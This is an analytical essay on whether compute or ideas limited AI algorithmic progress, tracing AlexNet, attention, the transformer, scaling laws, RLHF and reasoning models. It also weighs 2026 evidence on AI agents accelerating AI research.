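Barnett's figures are compatible with the scaling experiments because the figures measure how much compute an invention needed, while the experiments measure how much it helps at different compute budgets. The transformer took little compute to invent, and probably even less to show that it was better. The fitted curves put its gain at about 6 at 10^15 FLOP, although a group would first have had to find settings that worked. Measuring its gain at a compute budget thousands of times larger would have taken far more compute.

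The Chinchilla rule was harder to recognise because its benefit was almost invisible in small runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding the error required many massive runs. The calculated gains support the first explanation, but the forty-run test used little compute, which is evidence against the second.

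Some techniques make small models worse. Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and compared several techniques, including sparse attention and multi-query attention, with a plain baseline. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all the attention heads, mainly to make trained models run faster.

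| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the technique wasted compute. Someone who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have had good reason to give up on it. But two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and neither form of attention beat the baseline by this measure. The larger model's final loss, however, was lower with either form of attention than without. The experiment is better evidence that small tests can mislead than that these techniques help at scale.

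The gains from rotary encoding and layer normalization shrank in the larger model, although Sanderson and colleagues classify both techniques as independent of scale. Other researchers have found that the gains from some optimizers, the methods that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters, also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the speedup of the best ones over AdamW fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. It also found that many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

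A gain that disappears in a larger model may be recoverable. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting training with smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the difference to how layer normalization handled very small values and to attention that concentrated too heavily on the first token. Fixing both problems restored the gain. A group that tested the idea only at the larger size, without these fixes, would have rejected it.

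Small tests undervalue some ideas and overvalue others, so developers need large experiments to find out which ones work at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

More compute can also make a good idea easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a well-built one might be 1,000 times as efficient, and its advantage would still be obvious. With small models, the same mistakes could easily hide the advantage.

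Mixture of experts may also be a scale-dependent innovation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies, with estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent would raise the share of progress from such innovations above 88%.

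### Why estimates of progress disagree

Epoch AI's review covers several estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. Including margins of error, they range from about 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year. Some researchers choose a level of performance and look for models that reach it with less and less compute, which can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

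Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, says one of his papers assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated yearly rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is still about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. He thinks both scale-dependent innovations and better data contributed, but isn't sure they explain the full amount.

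Correct calculations can also give different rates of progress depending on which architecture they use as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. But if its gain over an ordinary transformer is always a factor of 2, progress measured against that transformer is zero.

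*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of shared progress. Among models without reasoning training, it finds that methods available across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute used at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, partly because of techniques specific to certain developers or models. Better methods had done more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to advance the most capable models.

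### Whether scaling chose the ideas

Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms could slow substantially if compute stopped growing, because developers would lose both the larger gains and the means to discover them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large models but offer another possible explanation, which is that developers expected to do large runs and so found methods that suited them. Without the compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked.

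On this view, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might have found better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett likewise expects scarcity to push researchers towards smaller experiments and inventions that need less compute. His list can't be used to test this, because it contains only techniques that developers chose for large models while compute was growing.

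## Whether the advances could have come earlier

If compute was the main limit on deep learning, quicker thinking would have brought its advances forward only a little, because researchers would still have had to wait for the chips. If ideas were the main limit, someone could have published the transformer years before 2017. There is good evidence for both views, but much of the evidence for one comes from a different period than the evidence for the other.

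### The case that compute set the dates

In May 2026, MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argued that hardware efficiency, the amount of computation a dollar buys, had been the main limit on AI for 70 years. Many of the ideas are old. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text, and he introduced the measure on which today's loss is based. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed using recurrent networks to predict the next word. That year, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr reviewed three decades of neural networks and wrote that slow computers kept them small, so the argument doesn't rest on hindsight alone.

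MIT FutureTech concedes that some important methods were still missing, but argues that more compute would have led to them sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted researchers and money. It similarly argues that data depended on compute, since people could fill the web with text only once computers were cheap enough for ordinary households.

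The group then estimated the cost of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, at 1946, 2012 and 2026 prices. For 1946 it used ENIAC, an early electronic computer that did about 500 operations a second and cost $487,000 to build. Running ENIAC at full power for nine years would have used about $237,000 of electricity and completed 1.4 × 10^11 operations. Scaled up to 10^26 FLOP and adjusted for inflation, the cost is about $9 × 10^21, or 70 million times the world's current annual output. The same training run would have cost about $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and costs about $105 million on rented H100s in 2026.

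The published comparison lists the fall in cost between 1946 and 2012 as a factor of 719 trillion, but the group's own inputs give about 720 billion. The error affects a later claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment before 2012. With the correct figure, efficiency grew less than twice as much as investment.

Hardware has kept improving at nearly its old rate since 2012, while spending has accelerated. The cost of computation fell about 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and has fallen about 1.4-fold a year since. MIT FutureTech describes the efficiency gains since 2012 as minimal, but it is comparing those 14 years with the 66 years before them.

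These corrections would not have helped Shannon. If the cost fell steadily, the run would still have cost around $100 trillion in 1990, which is most of what the world now produces in a year.

### The price of a first demonstration

Researchers could show that a new method worked with a much smaller model than Claude Opus. Training the smaller transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about one thirty-millionth of the compute used to train Claude Opus. The table applies MIT FutureTech's prices to both runs. The figures for 1990 and 2000 are rough because they assume that prices fell at a constant rate.

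| Year | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | $9 × 10^21 | $300 trillion |
| 1990 | $100 trillion | $3.5 million |
| 2000 | $1.7 trillion | $57,000 |
| 2012 | $12 billion | $400 |
| 2026 | $105 million | $3.50 |

The prices also apply only if the work can be spread over any number of machines. A single ENIAC would have needed about 200 million years for the smaller run.

Shannon's generation therefore lacked the compute to develop the transformer, and Elman's probably did too, since research takes many training runs and each would have cost millions. By 2012 the price was no longer an obstacle. MIT FutureTech says a government or very large company could in principle have paid for even the larger run that year, but nobody would have known what to train.

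GPT-3 also suggests that compute was no longer the only limit. Gwern points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind described in 2017. So DeepMind already had enough compute for a half-sized GPT-3 in the year the transformer appeared. It would still have needed the text, the software and a reason to think such a large model was worth the money.

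The same essay contains some of the better evidence for the opposite view. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computer prices to predict when hardware would become affordable for insect-level prototypes (the 2010s) and for the first systems approaching human ability (the 2020s). He got the dates roughly right without predicting any of the ideas. But "insect-level" is a loose standard, and people remember successful forecasts better than failed ones.

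### The hardware lottery

The type of hardware can matter as much as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" is the long neglect of neural networks. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Researchers were already arguing for highly parallel machines in the early 1980s, and some built special chips for neural networks, but there was no consumer market to fund repeated redesigns. Even in 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Demand for video games eventually funded the development of parallel chips. Software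 was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used Lisp and Prolog, which were good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

Hooker compares two projects from the years when this changed. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

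This example complicates the argument that compute was scarce. Google had plenty of computing power in 2012, and gamers could already buy graphics cards that provided it much more cheaply. The project lacked a good way to use those cards for that network, and that was partly a problem of software and ideas.

If hardware determines which ideas succeed, different chips might have favoured a design other than the transformer, so asking only when the transformer could have arrived is too narrow. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other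 hardware. The hardware lottery is therefore a plausible explanation for why some ideas were delayed, but it gives little help in estimating how long the delays were.

### A transformer on 2012 hardware

The transformer is a good test because its computing needs are known. Suppose one GTX 580, the card behind AlexNet, sustained 0.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about a third of its rated speed. The smaller transformer would then have taken

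3.3 × 10^18 / (0.5 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^6 seconds

or about 76 days. Eight cards sharing the work perfectly would have finished in about 10 days, as long as Sutskever's translation network took on eight newer cards in 2014.

These times are probably too long, because Vaswani and colleagues based their figure on a speed that their cards did not sustain throughout. The number of operations actually performed can be estimated from the size of the network. Each of the 100,000 training steps processed about 25,000 tokens in each language, and each pair of tokens used roughly 63 million weights. At six operations per weight, training required about 10^18 FLOP, which would take about three weeks on one GTX 580 or three days on eight.

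Limited memory would have complicated training but not prevented it. Training with Adam stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. For 65 million parameters, these take up about 1 GB of the card's 3 GB. The remaining 2 GB would not have been enough for a card's full share of the 25,000 token pairs, but the program could have processed them in smaller groups and added up the gradients before each update.

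Software would have been a bigger problem. Krizhevsky had to write his own code for convolutions, whereas the Google group had libraries that calculated gradients automatically. But a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, for which fast routines already existed, so a good programmer could probably have built one in a few months.

Several of the transformer's components were missing in 2012, including attention, Adam, subword tokens, residual connections and layer normalization. All of them could have run on the hardware of the time, so their absence supports the view that a lack of ideas limited progress. But it also makes an early transformer less likely, because someone would have had to think of several of them without the results that prompted each one, such as the poor scores on long sentences that led the Montreal group to attention. The training data would also have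 been somewhat worse, since the English-German dataset came from the 2014 contest.

The time taken by failed trials is the best argument that hardware still mattered. The Google group could train its smaller model in half a day. Eight GTX 580s would have needed three to ten days, so a similar search would have taken roughly five to twenty times as long. By Barnett's estimate of the compute, the training runs in the 2017 paper alone would have occupied the eight cards for one to four months. A hundred more full-length failed runs would have added nine months to two and a half years.

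A group in 2012 could have saved time by testing smaller models. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer's advantage is already clear at 10^15 FLOP, which one GTX 580 could perform in about half an hour. But the group would have been searching without knowing that a good design existed.

The hardware of 2012 could have supported the transformer, but a small group using it might have needed an extra year or two to find the architecture. A company with more GPUs would have had a shorter delay.

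### How few processors the famous papers used

Ilya Sutskever similarly argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that researchers need some compute to prove an idea, but not the largest amount available. He cited AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and estimated that the transformer experiments used 8 to 64 GPUs from 2017, equivalent to about two modern ones. He said the reasoning work behind o1 did not use an especially large amount of compute either.

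He thinks compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, however, because people had good ideas but could only give very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others. He has an interest in giving that answer, since the company had raised $3 billion and was competing with much richer laboratories. His processor counts also cover only the experiments that worked, not the whole search, though Google could have afforded even a search a hundred times as large in 2017.

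### What near-simultaneous discovery shows

When several groups reach the same idea within months of each other, after decades in which nobody did, something they all depended on has probably just changed. In a simple model, each of five groups has a 10% chance per year of finding an idea once the prerequisites exist. The first group succeeds after about two years on average, and the second about two and a half years later. If the chance is ten times as high, both periods are about a tenth as long. A short gap between independent discoveries therefore suggests that the first came soon after the prerequisites were in place.

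Attention looks like such a case, with four related papers between August 2013 and October 2014. On this model, the gaps between them suggest a wait shorter than the roughly four years since adequate graphics cards had become available. But more people were also training recurrent networks after the successes of 2012, which would have produced the same cluster of papers. The timing therefore doesn't show whether hardware or new interest had made attention easier to find.

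Scaling laws also have several origins. Hestness and colleagues cite theoretical work from 1992 that predicted power-law learning curves with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2. In 2017 they measured much smaller exponents, which theory had not explained. The same year, Sun and colleagues measured how image classification improved with more data. Theory had predicted the general shape of the curves long before, but getting useful numbers required large experiments. This is fairly good evidence that the availability of compute and data determined when scaling laws were established.

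The reasoning models that followed o1-preview within months were mostly quick imitations. DeepSeek's GRPO is better evidence of parallel progress because it came before o1-preview.

A common reply is that these groups were never really independent, because they read the same papers and hired the same people. Dario Amodei, for example, worked at Baidu before guiding OpenAI's scaling laws project, and DeepMind's memory paper cites the Montreal work on attention.

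The objection that simultaneous discoveries were not independent is strongest where the groups shared the idea itself or the news that it worked, and weaker where they shared only earlier results. If two groups read the same paper on encoder-decoder translation and each then thinks of attention, they have still discovered attention independently, because the paper was one of the prerequisites.

The transformer has no such close duplicate, since the rival group at Facebook chose convolutions. That fits a remark by Hestness and colleagues that advances in network design "often depend on unreliable epiphany". No other group seems to have corrected the Kaplan rule during the 26-month delay either. The absence of duplicates after publication is weak evidence, because by then other groups can simply use the result. But the fact that no other group made either advance earlier suggests that ideas,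 or doubts about the accepted rule, were scarcer than processors.

### A history without the transformer

In a 2021 online discussion about how much depended on the transformer, Paul Christiano, who had co-written OpenAI's early papers on human feedback, argued that AI progress is fairly smooth because large gains from a single clever idea become rarer as a field grows. He said he would be surprised to see an innovation soon that helped more than spending four times as much on compute.

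Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects more sudden jumps, asked whether the transformer would have passed that test in 2017. Christiano doubted it at first, but accepted that it would after looking at the translation results. He estimated a speedup of about 100 times for German and 10 times for French. Another participant rechecked the published figures and got estimates ranging from no speedup to more than 300 times, depending on which systems were compared. Christiano still did not think the change from LSTMs to transformers was a case of one idea turning a method that didn't scale into one that did.

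Gwern disagreed, arguing that LSTMs stopped benefiting much from extra size at around 100 million parameters. Without the transformer, he believed, OpenAI would have spent perhaps $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement and given up, and language modelling would have plateaued. He thought people could see this by "simply looking", because no recurrent network had kept improving with scale.

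Christiano replied that nobody can observe it that way, because it depends on what researchers would have done instead and how well that would have worked. Attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs by 2017, so he asked whether Gwern was imagining that it had never caught on, or that everyone had used it without ever trying self-attention. He called Gwern's account a bad guess and said it made him want to bet.

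Christiano has the better argument about method. After 2017, researchers had little reason to keep improving recurrent networks, so the lack of a large successful one doesn't show what they would have built if they had needed it. Self-attention also probably wouldn't have stayed undiscovered for long, since Parikh and colleagues had already used attention without recurrence in 2016. But later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support Gwern's narrower point that LSTMs scale worse than transformers. If a replacement for LSTMs had taken several more years to arrive, progress in the meantime would have been slower and more expensive.

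In a comment quoted in the online thread *Were RNNs all we needed?*, the AI researcher François Chollet observes that several recent designs roughly match transformers, and concludes that the dataset matters more than the architecture. If he is right, the field could have advanced with a different architecture. However, the designers of these newer networks already knew how well transformers worked and could borrow their normalization, training methods and data. The newer networks show that alternatives exist, but not that anyone would have found them by 2017.

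### An observation that would separate the two views

Experiments that run an old method on new hardware, or a new method on old hardware, can help show what had to exist before an advance was possible.

| Advance | Old method on newer hardware | New method on older hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition | Plain backpropagation set a record on handwritten digits in 2010 | One AlexNet run would have taken at least seven months on an ordinary processor |
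| Transformer | LSTMs improve with compute but fall further behind | Eight cards from 2012 could probably have trained it in days |

Image recognition was held back mainly by a lack of hardware and data, and the transformer mainly by a lack of ideas. But the second experiment leaves out the search for a working design, because whoever runs it already knows which design works. This omission is also the main weakness of the 2012 calculation.

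A better test would use researchers who don't know the answer. Someone could train a capable AI model only on text written before 2014 and ask many copies of it to improve machine translation. Some copies would get the equivalent of eight GTX 580s for a year, and others would get a thousand times as much. If both groups found something as good as the transformer at about the same rate, ideas were the limit. If only the group with more compute found it, the limit was the compute needed for trial and error, even though a single successful run would have needed little compute. The training text would have to be free of later material, because even one description of self-attention would invalidate the result.

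## How much of the calendar time was waiting

No one has run such an experiment yet, so the best evidence on waiting comes from the dates of the six advances. In the table, InstructGPT represents RLHF and o1 represents reasoning models.

| Advance | Idea first stated | Last hard prerequisite | Ready date | Result | Time waited | Residual delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1989 | ImageNet | 2009 | Autumn 2012 | 20 years | 3 years |
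| Attention | 2014 | Adequate graphics card | 2010 | September 2014 | none | 4 years |
| Transformer | 2016 | Attention | September 2014 | June 2017 | none | 2 years 9 months |
| Kaplan scaling laws | 1993 | Transformer | June 2017 | January 2020 | 24 years | 2 years 7 months |
| InstructGPT | 2012 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | January 2022 | 8 years | 1 year 8 months |
| o1 | Late 2021 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | September 2024 | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 6 months |
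| Total | | | | | about 53 years | 15 years 6 months |

Missing prerequisites delayed AlexNet by 20 years and RLHF by eight. They didn't delay attention or the transformer, because everything each idea needed was already available when someone thought of it. Reasoning models fall in between, because the wait for a base model was almost as long as the time OpenAI then spent making the idea work.

The 24-year gap for scaling laws is misleading as a measure of waiting. When Cortes and colleagues proposed predicting a network's error from smaller training runs, they could do this immediately for networks trained on handwritten digits. Only applying the method to transformers had to wait, because transformers did not exist yet.

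By these totals, waiting took up 77% of the time. But AlexNet and the scaling laws account for 44 of the 53 years, and without them waiting falls to just under half of the time.

### Changing one prerequisite in each chain

Each chain has at least one prerequisite that could reasonably go in the other class. Each row of the next table reclassifies one of these prerequisites and leaves the dates of the ideas and results unchanged.

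| Advance | Change | New ready date | Time waited | Residual delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ImageNet becomes soft, leaving CUDA | 2007 | 18 years | 5 years |
| Attention | Encoder-decoder translation becomes hard | June 2014 | none | 3 months |
| Transformer | Residual connections become hard | December 2015 | none | 1 year 6 months |
| Kaplan scaling laws | Transformer becomes soft, leaving the Billion Word collection | December 2013 | 20 years 6 months | 6 years 1 month |
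| InstructGPT | GPT-3 becomes soft, leaving GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 7 years | 2 years 11 months |
| o1 | GPT-4 becomes soft, leaving Minerva | June 2022 | 6 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Total | | | about 46 years | 18 years |

The total residual delay stays almost the same only because the changes partly cancel out. Making just the two changes that shorten it gives 10 years 6 months, and making just the four that lengthen it gives 23 years. The estimate for a single chain can be far less reliable. Attention's residual delay is either four years or three months, depending on whether anyone could have thought of attention without a working translation network.

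The total time waited depends on when each idea is considered to have begun. If scaling laws for language began with Baidu's 2017 measurements, their wait disappears and the total falls from 53 years to 29. Accepting Schmidhuber's claim that he described attention in 1991 would instead add 19 years to the 53. Neither choice affects the residual delay, so it is the more useful figure.

The totals also count some years several times, because the waits for AlexNet and the scaling laws overlapped. Following a single route through the chains avoids this. An adequate graphics card came out in 2010. Attention followed four years later, the transformer 2 years 9 months after that, GPT-4 after another 5 years 9 months, and o1 after another year and a half.

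On this route, residual delays account for about 8 of the 14 years, or 59%. The rest went into making base models larger and better. Only part of that time was spent waiting for hardware, since DeepMind had enough compute for a half-sized GPT-3 in 2017. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its release, so OpenAI's own researchers may have had their prerequisite by August 2022.

### What filled the residual delays

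The participants seldom distinguish between the time they spent thinking, persuading others, building and experimenting, but their accounts show roughly when work began. The table leaves out the Kaplan scaling laws for lack of a dated account of that work.

| Advance | Residual delay in months | Thinking and persuading | Building and experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 36 | about 24 | about 12 |
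| Attention | 48 | about 36 | about 12 |
| Transformer | 33 | 16 to 27 | 6 to 17 |
| InstructGPT | 20 | little | about 20 |
| o1 | 18 | some | most of the 18 |

About half of the 155 months passed before the successful group started work. In those months, the main obstacle for AlexNet was that few people believed in its design, which was more than 20 years old. For attention and the transformer, the main obstacle was that too few people were thinking about the problem. Once Bahdanau had the final version of his idea, he and Cho needed only days to see that it worked.

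The two latest advances, InstructGPT and o1, have almost no such gap. OpenAI was already working on human feedback when GPT-3 appeared, and on reasoning when GPT-4 appeared. Most of InstructGPT's 20 months went into collecting and ranking data. Apart from the argument over processors, o1's 18 months went into experiments and engineering.

Faster thinking would have helped least with experiments that had to be run one after another. Krizhevsky's runs took five to six days each, so one computer could complete about 65 in the year he spent making adjustments. If each adjustment depended on the previous result, a researcher who thought ten times as fast would still have seen only about 65 results. Better choices could have reduced the number of runs he needed, and more computers would have let him try several settings at once. The transformer group waited less for each result because it could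 train its smaller model overnight.

### Waiting in one field is work in another

In the 20 years before ImageNet, only people who wanted to train convolutional networks were waiting. Others were designing graphics processors, building search engines and putting photographs on the web. Much of this work also needed ideas, so better thinking could have shortened some of the waits.

ImageNet is the clearest example, because moving its labelling to Amazon Mechanical Turk cut an estimated 18 years of work to two. CUDA was also partly an idea, because it let existing kinds of processor do general calculations. Better rules for choosing web pages account for most of the twelvefold reduction in compute that Patel and Han measured between the 2019 and 2025 corpora.

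Faster thinking can save less time on physical construction. Faster designers might shorten the two to three years that Hooker gives for developing a new chip, but a chip factory needs foundations, machines and trial production no matter who designs it. A much larger pretraining run faces the same kind of limit because, according to McGrew, it must wait years for a new data centre.

More efficient methods let researchers avoid some of these waits, because halving the compute a model needs has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But several of the largest efficiency gains, including the transformer's, grow with scale, so researchers may need more hardware to find out how large the gains are.

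### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a formula for how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in methods, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking that researchers do. All three start at 1. ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, more thinking alone can't raise Y above a certain maximum. If ρ is zero, Y equals √(KL), so it has no maximum.

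Keeping K at 1 gives these speeds:

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no maximum |

With ten times the thinking, the value of ρ hardly matters. With a thousand times, it makes more than a sixfold difference.

The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought argues that the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because better methods let experiments use fewer resources and partly because washing-machine factories have no equivalent of a small-scale test. The economic estimates also rely on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. These are good reasons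 to distrust −0.4, but they give weaker support for any particular replacement. Forethought's preferred range rests largely on judgements about what abundant researchers could do.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so such experiments have become scarcer, yet progress has not slowed.

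The six chains suggest that no single value of ρ fits all research. A group looking for the transformer could have learned a lot from small models, so careful thought could have replaced many large runs. But a thousand brilliant researchers trying to develop InstructGPT or o1 with only GPT-2 might have found very little.

### Many researchers or faster ones

The formula treats ten researchers the same as one who thinks ten times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI objects to assuming that research can absorb any number of extra researchers. Trammell points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have made only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks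 and combine the results.

Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More processors allow more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily make each one proportionately faster. When Sutskever's team spread its translation network over eight GPUs instead of one, training ran only 3.7 times as fast. Better chips or software can reduce the time per step, but someone has to develop them first.

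Coordination is a separate limit. Thousands of copies of one AI model can share code and results without years of education, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But the copies also share biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The race to replace recurrence in translation illustrates the value of variety, because Facebook's researchers chose convolutions while Google's chose self-attention.

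Trammell calls the tools for dividing and combining research parallelization technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. What happens after automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

| Parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | Progress accelerates as conventional models predict |
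| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

The first two cases also require that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case will apply, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

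Trammell thinks that, in the past, a shortage of researchers and equipment usually mattered more than difficulty in dividing the work. The delays before attention and the transformer fit this view, since so few people were working on the problems they solved. More researchers would probably have shortened those delays, but they would have helped less with a sequence like InstructGPT's, in which an early model had to attract users before their prompts could be used to train the next one.

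### Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

By late 2026, AI agents were doing a substantial part of the research at leading laboratories, so their effect on real projects was partly measurable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers agent use, researchers' time, code changes and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks that involved running trained models (inference).

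Checking a run can keep it from being wasted, though it doesn't make the run finish sooner. A competent agent could have stopped the overnight run in which Ziegler's group accidentally reversed the reward. The failures on inference code matter because reasoning models generate millions of answers during training.

Agents with a 46% success rate could shorten a project by less than 46%. Suppose a one-year project consists of six months of human work and six months of training runs, with no overlap. If agents did 46% of the human work instantly, the project would still take more than nine months, a speed-up of 1.3 times. OpenAI's task figures measure how much work agents can take over, but not how much of that work was on the critical path.

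In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with humans still involved. This would be expected if the automated components were not on the critical path, but also if the agents saved little time overall. The finding is therefore consistent with long waits for experiments but is not evidence of them.

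The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic the following month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or it may have contributed a great deal without speeding up the trend, but we can't tell which from an interview.

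The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

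On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

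In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It must therefore have been possible to shorten some of the time between improvements without a matching increase in hardware.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. A model's abilities depend on both its training compute and its methods. Cotra argues that if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Better methods in turn depend on both thinking and compute for experiments. If the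 two matter equally, as in the formula with ρ at zero, thinking must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times.

Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current speed-up at perhaps ten times, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If they are right, a very large increase in thinking speed has only doubled the pace of progress, which suggests that other inputs still matter a lot.

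But the comparison can't show how tight the limit is. With twelve times the thinking and the same compute, the formula gives 2.6 times the progress in methods at a ρ of −0.4, 3.0 at −0.2 and 3.5 at zero. METR's estimate is too uncertain, and the staff's too informal, to distinguish between these values. Progress could therefore have a hard limit that is nearly undetectable at today's speeds.

METR's measurement also covers only about a year of acceleration, which is shorter than every residual delay in the first table. Index scores can rise faster because a developer adds known techniques to its models sooner, even if no one discovers an advance comparable to the transformer any earlier.
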